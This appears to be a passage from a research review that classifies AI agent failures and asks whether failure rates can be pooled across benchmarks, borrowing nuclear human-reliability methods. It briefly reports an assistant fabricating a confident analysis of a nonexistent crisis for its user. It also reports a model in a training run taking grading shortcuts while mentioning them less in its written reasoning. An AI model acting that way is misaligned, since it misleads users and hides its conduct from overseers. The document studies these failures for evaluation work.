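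*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to sorting by function, on a much larger scale. It analyses about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks, which include customer service, tool use and the same simulated household. Its three categories are action–plan failures, monitoring failures and failures to evaluate the outcome. Each category is divided into types of failure, which are linked to skills such as tracking the state of a task, following a policy or correcting oneself. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, which mildly supports the first premise, that the categories can be independent of any one benchmark. However, a pattern can recur on every benchmark and still be ten times as frequent on one as on another.

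### Stages and symptoms

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers teams of agents that divide a job among themselves, such as one agent that writes code and another that reviews it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it without setting categories in advance. Six experts, each working for more than 20 hours, read 150 traces from five such systems doing programming and mathematics, until they found no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled traces in batches of five, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa.

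That figure comes from people who had just negotiated the definitions, and it covers only a handful of traces. Annotators using the finished list on two new systems and two new benchmarks reached 0.79, which is a better guide to how the list would work elsewhere. That is still high for this kind of label. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, three graduate students matched the final label for the source of the risk 84.7% of the time, but for the failure mode only 67.3%.

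MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The system design group includes repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%) and disobeying an assigned role (1.5%). The group for misalignment between agents includes withholding information that another agent needs. The verification group includes stopping too early and accepting a wrong result. Cemri and colleagues also place each mode at the stages where its causes tend to arise (before, during or after the work). However, the modes are mostly symptoms. "Step repetition", for example, describes what an observer sees in the trace, with little indication of the cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this problem by recording a fault's type, symptom and root cause separately, since different faults can produce similar symptoms.

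The percentages come from 1,642 traces of seven multi-agent systems, which failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the traces, and 1,432 of them have no other labels. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were correct. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancel in the total, since it would report about 92 failures for every 100 real ones, but they may not cancel within each mode. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or models of similar age, so the percentages will probably go out of date sooner than the modes.

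*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) classifies failures by stage of work in agents that search the web at length to answer a question. It divides each trace into short spans and assigns each span one of eight stages: planning, retrieval, source verification, extraction, computation, decision-making, recovery or finalization. Spans that contain an error get a second label for the fault. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, groups fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the input, the model's reasoning or the surrounding system. That list is conceptual and has no trace counts of its own.

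*AgentRx* (2026) labels only the critical failure in each trace. It uses a checklist of yes/no questions to distinguish its nine categories. For example, an agent that departs from a correct plan has an adherence failure, while an agent whose plan was wrong from the start has a misalignment between intent and plan. The categories mix principles, since some describe the agent's behaviour and others describe the user's request or the state of the network.

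### Failures that every check missed

All of the trace collections above come from graded tasks. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, looked at failures that nobody noticed at first. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to one user by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automatic checks showed it working. Eight came from an omitted operating step or a blocked diagnostic tool. In five, a layer of software suppressed an error or removed information about its cause. Four came from wrong assumptions about the production setup, four from fabrication, and one from a quirk of the operating system.

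In one of the fabrications, a malformed character caused a web request to fail, and a logging bug stored the resulting error messages where news should have been. The language model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The NRC sorts by function instead of by workplace for much the same reason. However, the counts come from a single system, and its operator and an AI assistant classified the incidents, with no independent annotator. The counts also exclude all non-silent failures and any that are still unnoticed. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, which is the more useful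 number for a pooled database. A collection of benchmark traces would probably contain few such failures, because a benchmark's scoring rule is also an automatic check.

### Where the categories fit, and where they don't

The table places the main categories of five lists under the NRC's functions. A dash means that the list has no clear counterpart.

| NRC function | AgentErrorTaxonomy | MAST | TRACE | AgentRx | Silent-failure classes |
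|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | – | – | Monitoring | – | – |
| Understanding | Reflection (outcome misread) | Completion not recognised | Monitoring | Tool output misinterpreted | Fabrication from polluted input |
| Decisionmaking | Planning | Task derailment | Action–plan | Intent–plan misalignment | – |
| Action execution | Action | – | Action–plan | Plan not followed; invalid tool call | – |
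| Interteam coordination | – | Information withheld; no request for clarification; role disobeyed | – | – | – |
| **No place:** retention | Memory | Context lost | – | – | – |
| **No clear place:** verification | Reflection (progress misjudged) | Stopping too early; wrong result accepted | Outcome evaluation | – | – |
| **No place:** poor task specification | – | Unclear roles or stopping rules | – | Under-specified request; unsupported request | – |
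| **No place:** system faults | System | – | – | System failure; guardrails triggered | Platform quirks; wrong assumptions; swallowed errors; omitted steps |
| **Could fit several functions** | – | Steps repeated; task requirements disobeyed | – | Invented information | – |

Assigning these failure categories to cognitive functions is a judgment call. For example, *AgentRx* defines intent–plan misalignment as making the wrong plan after reading the request correctly, which is a failure of decisionmaking. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which introduces the same nine categories, describes it as misunderstanding the request and so planning wrongly, which is a failure of understanding.

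Repeated steps are even harder to place, because each list attributes them to a different cause. MAST files them under system design and *OSReward* under reasoning and planning. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts them under control flow, along with stopping too early or too late. *TRAIL* (2025), a set of expert-annotated agent traces, treats repeated tool calls as a shortcoming in planning, context management and tool use together.

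The nearly empty row for detection is a bigger problem for the proposal than the awkward labels. An agent that overlooks a line in a long document usually leaves no sign of it at that point in the trace, so the annotator labels the bad decision that appears some steps later. The lists for computer-use agents do have a perception category, perhaps because an annotator can compare the screenshot with what the agent wrote about it. For text, the annotator would have to work out which lines mattered and then check whether the agent used them.

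The NRC's functions exclude system faults because engineers model equipment failures separately from human error. The same separation makes sense for agents, and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses simple parsing rules to pick out system-level errors before a language model judges the rest. But a function database should include an agent's failure to handle a fault, with the fault itself recorded as a context factor. In *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), people reviewed 257 cases that agents had left unresolved and found 47 in which the agent had failed to recognise or deal with a faulty tool.

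A poor task specification is also better recorded as a context factor, since the NRC already has a factor for the quality of the information available. Evaluators seem able to separate it from the agent's failures. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators distinguished agent failures on a software benchmark from defects in the task, such as ambiguous instructions or unreliable tests, with a kappa of 0.929.

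Verification is the most serious omission. In the largest group in *Debugging the Debuggers*, 83 of the 257 cases, agents went ahead without adequately checking whether they had achieved the intended outcome. The NRC includes checking the result of a step in action execution, which would put these cases in the same category as malformed commands, although the two are probably affected by different conditions. A missing check matters only if something else has already gone wrong. A database could make verification a separate function, provided it also recorded the error that the check should have caught.

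Coordination is the one function for which AI researchers have far more material than the NRC. Besides MAST's traces, they have *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which examines 3,211 failed traces of agents debating an answer. The most common problems involve recovery and consensus, such as agents agreeing too early or failing to correct one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that multi-agent failures often resemble those of human teams but can be more common. The data come from a specialised part of the field, but they may be the easiest to turn into rates because agents coordinate by sending messages and the trace records every message, though withheld information leaves no message to count.

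### Equal shares, different rates

Most of these studies publish each type's share of all failures. *UniACE* (2026), for instance, has a language model assign one or more of six categories to every failed run, then reports how the labels are distributed. MAST's percentages also appear to be shares, because they add up to 100%, which rates per trace need not do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failure studies, gives them as about 42% for specification problems, 37% for misalignment between agents, and the remainder for verification.

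Suppose evaluators find 50 failures in an agent's software repairs and 50 in its work for an airline, and then count how often each cognitive function was needed.

| Work | Type of failure | Failures | Share of the 50 | Opportunities | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Missed a line | 10 | 20% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Software repair | Chose a bad plan | 10 | 20% | 50 | 20% |
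| Airline requests | Missed a line | 10 | 20% | 100 | 10% |

All three failure types have the same share, but their rates differ. During repairs, the agent misses one line in 200 and chooses a bad plan one time in five. In the airline work, it misses lines 20 times as often. Someone who compared only the shares would conclude that missed lines are equally common in both jobs and pool the two sets.

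The share of failures in each category still helps a developer decide what to fix first in the same system doing the same work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, warns against using these shares as base rates for other agents, because a published distribution reflects the tasks, systems and permissions of one study.

The error counts aren't comparable either. *Aegis* (2025) analyses 142 failed traces and counts only the first failed subtask in each, ignoring slips that the agent corrected without harm. *TRAIL*'s annotators marked every error they found, 841 in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. Counting every error gives extra weight to long runs in which one early mistake causes many later ones, while counting only the first misses independent errors that would have made the task fail anyway.

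Some published data include more than shares. The MAST dataset, *MAD*, records whether each of the 14 modes occurred in each trace, so anyone can calculate the fraction of traces with a given mode. But that fraction depends heavily on trace length. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a certain error at each step, the error will occur in about 10% of ten-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs.

The deep-research spans come closest to supplying real denominators. Every span has a stage label, whether or not it contains an error, so dividing the faulty retrieval spans by all retrieval spans gives an error rate for retrieval. The work took seven experts more than 300 hours each, on traces from a pool of 2,790 runs. But a span exists only if the agent attempted the step, so an agent that never verifies a source has no verification spans and no verification errors, even though it failed at every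 opportunity. To count those failures, the evaluators would have to apply a need test like the one described earlier, based on what the task required.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 runs on four benchmarks, including successful runs. Its annotators agreed 89.1% of the time. The smallest model tested completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high proportion of correct steps. Calculating failure rates per step could make a poor agent look reliable, because many steps are easy and don't require the cognitive functions that decide the outcome.

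Evaluators can also create the opportunities deliberately. *ProbeAgent* (2026) forms an explanation of why an agent failed, then builds new executable tests to see whether the failure recurs. The evaluator knows how many times each test required the function, which gives the denominator of the failure rate. A faulty environment or a checker that accepts shortcuts would corrupt both the numerator and the denominator. Tests aimed at a known weakness will also give a higher rate than ordinary work would.

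### A separate list for each system

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), some of whom also made MAST, present the most direct challenge to a shared list. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, they argue that every agent system needs its own list, which a program should derive from the system's traces. Their method, called ATLAS in the conference abstract and AdaMAST in the full paper, produces 15 to 30 failure codes for a typical system.

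Language models first extract the domain, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour from the traces. They then propose codes in three fixed groups, depending on whether the remedy lies in the software around the agents, in one agent's role, or in supplying missing knowledge of the subject. After the program removes duplicates and unsupported codes, four language models independently label traces that it had set aside. If their average kappa for the broad areas of failure reaches 0.75, the program accepts the list. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames codes and tries again. Agreement between models shows only that they apply the codes consistently. To check whether the codes are right, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared the labels with those of human experts on *TRAIL*. With the same labelling models and prompts, the derived codes reached a kappa of 0.682 against the experts, compared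 with 0.516 for *TRAIL*'s own 20 categories. The full ATLAS procedure raised the derived codes' kappa to 0.725.

The main tests measured whether the codes help agents improve. In one, agents repairing software bugs paused to check their recent steps against a list of failures.

| What the agent checked against | Claude Code | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.0% | 50% |
| Its own free-text reflections | not tested | 60% |
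| MAST's 14 modes | 67.3% | 68% |
| Codes from its own traces | 70.7% | 70% |

With SWE-agent, most of the gain came from reflecting at all and from having some list to reflect with. The tailored list's advantage over MAST was one bug out of 50. When a model had to choose the best of five attempts at command-line tasks, the advantage was larger on two of three agent systems, at 4.5 and 3.4 percentage points. On the third it was 1.1 points, but there the tailored list reached 89.9%, the highest score possible with the recorded attempts.

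Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues argue against one universal list because the lists they generated for six domains have little in common. They measured the overlap of each pair by dividing the number of codes the two lists shared by the number of different codes across both. The average was 0.14, which is the overlap of two 20-code lists that share five codes. They argue that no general list would include a programming agent's commitment to a greedy strategy (taking the best-looking option at each step) on a problem that requires comparing whole sequences of choices.

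However, when they grouped the codes into broad families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50. Two lists of 12 families would have this overlap if they shared eight. This pattern is close to what one would expect from the NRC's scheme, which has few functions and many specific failure modes. Some of the difference between codes may also come from how the models happened to name them. Deriving several lists from the same system would show how much. The results are evidence against a universal list of detailed modes, but much weaker evidence against a universal list of functions.

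Unlike a tailored list, a shared one also works on a new system before there are any traces to learn from, and it lets people compare systems. IBM and UC Berkeley, for example, applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in corporate computer systems, where a success rate of 14% wouldn't show what to change. A shared list can also catch failures that a tailored one misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends building categories from one's own traces, but acknowledges that an early home-made list left out the failures that dominated the project, although public lists covered related categories. Tailored categories may become outdated quickly. During one automated search for better agent designs, 12 of the 28 categories had stopped appearing by the 92nd round.

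Pooling requires shared categories at some level. *BenchTrace* (2026) combines them with task-specific ones by keeping three fixed classes (system, strategy and operation failures) and giving each task its own list of modes within them. A function database could also combine the two by adding a field to each local code that names its cognitive function. The greedy strategy would fit fairly clearly under decision-making. Other codes would be harder to place. For example, when the Claude Code agent ignores import errors while checking its work, it could be failing to notice the error, to understand that it mattered, or to verify the repair.

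## Deciding which function failed

The second premise holds only if people or programs that read the same failed trace assign the failure to the same function. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a booking program that shows some flight times an hour late.

1. The agent mistypes a file name, gets an error message and opens the right file.
2. It runs the tests and gets a log of 400 lines. Line 212 warns that the program could not load its time-zone settings and used a default. The agent never mentions this line.
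3. It writes that the fault must lie in the date parser, the module that turns text into dates.
4. It plans to change how the parser handles summer time.
5. It makes exactly the edit it planned.
6. It runs only the parser's own tests, which pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

The flight times are still wrong, because the settings still don't load. The function that goes into the database depends on the annotator's rule.

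| Rule | Step | Function recorded |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 1 | Action execution |
| Root-cause step | 2 | Detection |
| Last error | 6 | Verification (part of action execution on the NRC's list) |
| Every error | 1, 2, 3, 6 and perhaps 4 | Up to five functions |

The first-error rule picks a typing mistake that did no harm. The root-cause rule is more sensible, but it picks step 2 only because its definition includes the word "earliest". Correcting step 3 or step 4 would also have saved the task, and a full test run at step 6 might have too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) makes the same choice explicit in its labelling prompt, which instructs a language model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly, and to pass over later steps that only repeat or amplify the mistake.

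That rule helps a developer find what to repair, but a function database that used it would record almost no verification failures, because a missing check is rarely the earliest mistake. For failure rates, it is better to judge each opportunity separately, based on what the agent had at that point, and to record the root cause in a separate field. The plan at step 4 then counts as a success, because it was reasonable if the parser was at fault. Step 3 counts as a failure only if the rest of the log gave the agent reason to doubt the parser.

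### How well readers find the step

In most experiments, researchers have looked for the step that caused a failure and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and spent about 84 hours labelling them. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until all three agreed, so the final labels don't show how often two experts would have picked the same step independently.

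Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On a mature, hand-built system, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

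Results have since improved a good deal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report a best published step accuracy of 52% for the automatically generated teams in Who&When and 28% for the hand-built one. They compared these scores with rules that ignore the log's content. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the generated teams. Always naming the last step is right 12% of the time for the hand-built team, more often than the best original method.

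On three sets of customer-service failures, always naming the last step as the mistake was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and the labelling convention places the mistake at the step where it did so. Only 66 of one agent's 596 failures contained an action that provably made the goal impossible to reach. Much of the apparent error of models that read the traces also comes from not knowing this convention. When Naagarajan and Streif told one such model where the convention places the mistake, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

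In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked labels against the agent's chance of success instead of against other labels. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software bugs, restored the agent to many points in each run, and let it continue from those points a total of 15,576 times. The agent's chance of success at a given point is the share of continuations from there that succeed, and the decisive step is the one where this chance falls most.

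Four OpenAI models read the same runs and named 162 steps as the first mistake, but only seven of these labels matched the decisive step. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the distinct labelled steps directly, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately from the same pages, agreed on 15 of 30 failures, and many of the steps they labelled also did not lower the agent's chance of success.

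Matching the exact step is a strict test. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, and when Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. For a function database, the direction of the models' errors matters more. The decisive step was usually one where the agent read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, but the models put 31% of their labels on edits, where the wrong diagnosis becomes visible in the code. A database built from such labels would probably undercount failures of understanding.

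Step accuracy may still understate how well readers can name the function that failed. Two people who disagree about whether the booking agent went wrong at line 212 or three steps later can agree that it misunderstood the log. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, comes closer to testing this. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed traces and 18 types of error, which cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know the step and type of each error. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones, and the experimenters' choices affect how often each type appears, so the dataset can't show how often each type occurs naturally.

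### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can flatter annotators when one label is rare. Suppose two people read 100 failures, and each labels 10 of them as detection. They agree on 5 of the detection failures and on 85 that are something else, so they agree 90% of the time. But two people who handed out the same number of labels at random would both say detection 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say something else 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for 82% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually fill:

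kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 is much weaker than 90% agreement suggests, and it is consistent with the annotators sharing only half of each other's detection labels. MAST's annotators reached 0.79 on systems they had not seen before. A high kappa shows that annotators apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still pick the wrong function. Annotators could all follow the last-error rule perfectly and still put the booking agent's failure under verification.

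### One error, two possible functions

Annotators can agree on where an error happened and still not know which function failed. The NRC staff faced this problem with meter readings. Someone who reports the wrong value may have misread the needle or written down the wrong digits, so the error could count as detection or action execution. Xing and colleagues split the rate of such errors evenly between the two functions, unless the source suggested otherwise.

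Suppose operators make 60 errors in 10,000 meter readings. They misread the meter 50 times and write down a correct reading wrongly 10 times, but the analyst can identify the type of error from the records in only 25 cases: 20 misreadings and 5 writing errors. The analyst could treat the 60 errors in several ways.

| Treatment | Detection errors | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50 | 10 |
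| Divide by two | 30 | 30 |
| Fractional labels, based on the 25 clear cases | 48 | 12 |
| Both labels for every error | 60 | 60 |
| "Unspecified" class for the 35 unclear cases | 20 to 55 | 5 to 40 |

Splitting each error evenly between the two labels keeps the total right but makes the execution rate three times too high. An analyst with no evidence either way would choose an even split, but here there is some evidence. Giving each error both labels doubles the total. Fractions based on the clear cases come closest to the truth, but only because the unclear cases happen to split in about the same way. If writing errors rarely leave a record, these fractions would be wrong too.

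The "unspecified" class is the safest way to store the data, although its ranges are too wide for most uses. An analyst can still apply fractions when calculating a rate and replace them if better evidence turns up. A fraction stored in place of the original label would be hard to undo. AI evaluators can often get better evidence by rerunning the agent.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

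To find out whether the booking agent noticed line 212, an annotator would naturally look at its written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. The failure would seem to be one of understanding if the agent wrote that the warning looked harmless, and one of detection if it wrote nothing about the warning.

But a model's written reasoning is also an output, and training can change it separately from the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that during one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing code that only satisfies the tests. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from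 11.2% to 36.4%.

A passage from Google's full safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning declined. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, those mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Someone who counted shortcuts from the reasoning alone would have recorded an improvement even though shortcuts were becoming more common.

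The case involves deliberate misconduct and a training mistake, so written reasoning may be more informative when an agent's error is unintentional. But an annotator rarely knows how training affected a model's reasoning, and the agent may have noticed line 212 even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it treats reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates misbehaviour, and that it also checks how changing the situation affects what the model does.

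### Changing one thing and running the agent again

Evaluators can test a label by returning the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue. Suppose they restore the booking agent to the end of step 2 and run it 20 times under each of four conditions. The table shows results that two agents might produce.

| Added after step 2 | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
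| Nothing | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| A pointer to an irrelevant line of the log | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| A pointer to line 212 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| A pointer to line 212 and the correct diagnosis | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Agent A does well once it has the line, so it failed at detection. Agent B failed at understanding, because it still blames the parser when it has the line. Their original traces could be identical. The irrelevant pointer is a control that shows whether any interruption would have made the agent reread the log. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a similar method to improve how agents manage their context. When a trace alone doesn't explain a failure, its program replays a decision with edited context to find out whether the agent's information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted.

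Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on an executed counterfactual experiment or on a method that such experiments have validated. They point out that a reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. They also show that a restored state may not match the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each state with a fixed script. With a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and with a rate of 20%, 20 did.

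The saved states left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, all 24 runs matched. The divergence never changed the final grade, and the runs used no language model, so its effect on real agents is unknown.

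The apparent source of the added information matters too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same false claim either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, tool or memory. Changing the apparent source raised models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. A pointer to line 212 should therefore look like ordinary output from the test program, because an agent may take a user's message more seriously than the log.

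*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can correct a failed run. Its 62 failures come from a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, correct stock records and send emails. A model reads the failed run and picks one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues from the replacement action five times. The score is the agent's success rate in these reruns minus its success rate when it repeats its original action at that step. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, raising success by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable.

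Scoring by agreement would have produced a different ranking. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as the other models most often, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures. In one failure, the agent had sent a customer an incorrect or incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once when it sent its original email again. Two other models made the agent read an order record nine steps earlier, which raised its successes from none to three out of five. Both repairs helped, although the first suggests a failure of execution and the second a failure of detection.

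A rerun can therefore show that a proposed label is wrong, but more than one label may still fit. For such cases, Shen and colleagues calculate each step's share of responsibility as the fall in the agent's chance of success at that step, divided by its initial chance. Suppose the booking agent starts with a 60% chance, which falls to 45% when it moves on from the log, to 12% when it blames the parser, and to zero when it reports success. The shares are then 25% for detection, 55% for understanding and 20% for verification. These shares describe each function's contribution to one lost task, but in a failure rate the missing check still counts as one whole failure at one opportunity.

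The second premise is only partly true. Annotators can apply broad categories consistently if they share an explicit rule, but labels based only on reading a run are often wrong about the cause, and some failures have no single cause. Reruns give better evidence, but Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. Evaluators could therefore rerun only a sample of failures and would have to use that sample to estimate the error in the other labels.

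### What mislabelling does to a rare failure

Suppose a labelling program reads 1,000 failures. For each type of failure, it recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly applies the label to 5% of the other failures.

| Real cases | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Total labelled | Total compared with real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 390 | 2.5% too low |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 35% too high |
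| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | More than three times too high |

The program is equally accurate in every row. It overcounts the rare type because it can wrongly apply that label to any of 980 other failures but can miss at most 20 real cases. If the 20 are coordination failures and the agents had 4,000 opportunities to coordinate, the true failure rate is 0.5%, but the rate calculated from the database would be 1.7%. The program's plain accuracy is still high, because it correctly decides whether the label applies for 94.9% of the 1,000 failures, but its kappa against the true labels is only 0.40.

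If an analyst knows both error rates exactly, simple algebra recovers the real number:

real cases = (67 − 0.05 × 1,000) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20

But if the analyst believes that the program wrongly labels 4% of the other failures instead of 5%, the estimate becomes 31, and at 6% it becomes 8. Measuring that error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would require checking the labels on about 1,800 failures of other types, more than the whole collection contains. For a rare type, it takes much less work to recheck the 67 labelled cases, rerunning the agent where possible. If the recheck is accurate, it leaves the 18 real cases and a rate of 0.45%, which is slightly too low because the program missed two.

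## When failures under one label can be pooled, and what that saves

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator can pool failures from different benchmarks only if the third premise holds, which requires the failure rate for a given function and context to be the same in every source. A source is one benchmark run with one model and one set of tools. If the rates are the same, the results are exchangeable in the strict sense, meaning that swapping the source names between records wouldn't change the probability of the data.

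A weaker condition is often enough. Failure rates can differ between sources, as long as evaluators can't predict from the records which source will have the higher rate. The sources are then exchangeable, although their individual results aren't. This justifies partial pooling, but not complete pooling, which treats all the results as one sample and needs the strict condition. If one benchmark hides its error messages from the agent, evaluators who know this will expect more failures there, so even the weaker condition isn't met until they record hidden error messages as a context factor.

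### What each record must hold

Nobody can check either condition without knowing how each result came about. A usable record needs at least these fields.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Benchmark name and release | Nobody can compare rates between sources |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | Old and new versions blend into one rate |
| Tools and surrounding software | Command line; release of the agent program | Effects of the software look like effects of the model |
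| Function | Action execution | There is nothing to pool by |
| Failure mode | Edited the wrong file | Failures with different causes merge |
| Context factors | No error messages; 12 similar file names | Easy and hard conditions share one rate |
| Opportunities | 400 | Analysts can calculate shares but not rates |
| Failures | 8, before any correction | Sources that ignore corrected errors look better than they are |
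| Recovery | The agent corrected 5 of the 8 | Harmless slips look the same as fatal ones |

Evaluators often leave out the surrounding software, which can greatly affect results. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, a gap that *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes to different testing programs. For agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well results from two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) agree on which models are better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents reproduce scientific results.

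Evaluators wouldn't have to design the record from scratch, because Batzner and colleagues built a shared format for evaluation results. By May 2026, their collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The format stores who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, optionally, full agent traces. It marks an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. Context factors need the same rule, because the absence of a note about interruptions doesn't show that there were none. The format's main blocks have no fields for cognitive functions or opportunities, but contributors can add extra details to a record.

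### Counting the opportunities

The simplest denominator is the number of runs. *EvoSim* (2026) uses it for six kinds of failure in scientific modelling tasks. Repeats of one failure within a run count once, and a failure counts only if it stays unresolved or materially affects the result. By this rule, errors in the physical model affected 33 of 45 runs in one condition and 21 of 45 in the other. Counting runs works well there because both conditions used the same tasks, but it works badly for pooling across benchmarks, where one run may need a function twice and another 200 times.

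The NRC has a better denominator in its simulator database, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA). The agency developed it with the operator of a Texas nuclear plant, where crews regularly practise emergencies in a simulator. *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* (Chang, Franklin and Criscione, 2016) describes the process. Before an exercise, trainers list the items the crew will have to carry out. One item might be to shut down emergency diesel generators that have lost their cooling water by hand, before they trip automatically. The trainers label each item with a main cognitive function and a set of context factors, then rate every crew on it. Each crew's performance on an item is one datapoint, so the database records successes as well as failures.

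AI evaluators could do the same by applying the need test to a task before anyone reads the trace. But agents choose their own routes, so the list can include only what every successful route requires. Annotators would have to find the remaining opportunities in the trace. They would also need a rule for retries, and a reasonable one is to count a retry as a new opportunity only if the agent has received new information since its last attempt. Otherwise an agent that repeats one failed search twelve times would add twelve failures to the database.

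SACADA also shows why failures and recoveries need separate fields. In one exercise, a crew took too long to switch to the procedure for an overheating reactor core. The supervisor noticed, the crew switched, and the delay had no effect on control of the plant. The trainers still rated the item unsatisfactory, because training standards are stricter than risk analysts' definition of failure, which normally requires the loss of a plant function. An analyst who counted such ratings as failures by that definition would overestimate the risk.

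Opportunities within one run are rarely independent, since an agent that misunderstands a folder's layout may pick the wrong file repeatedly. If m is the number of opportunities per run and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same run, N opportunities carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten runs of 30 opportunities and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 opportunities are equivalent to 300 / 3.9, or about 77, independent ones.

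Repeated attempts at the same question raise a similar problem. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions produced more consistent results across repeated attempts but larger differences between questions. Asking the same table question again therefore adds less information than asking a new one.

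### How much testing pooling saves

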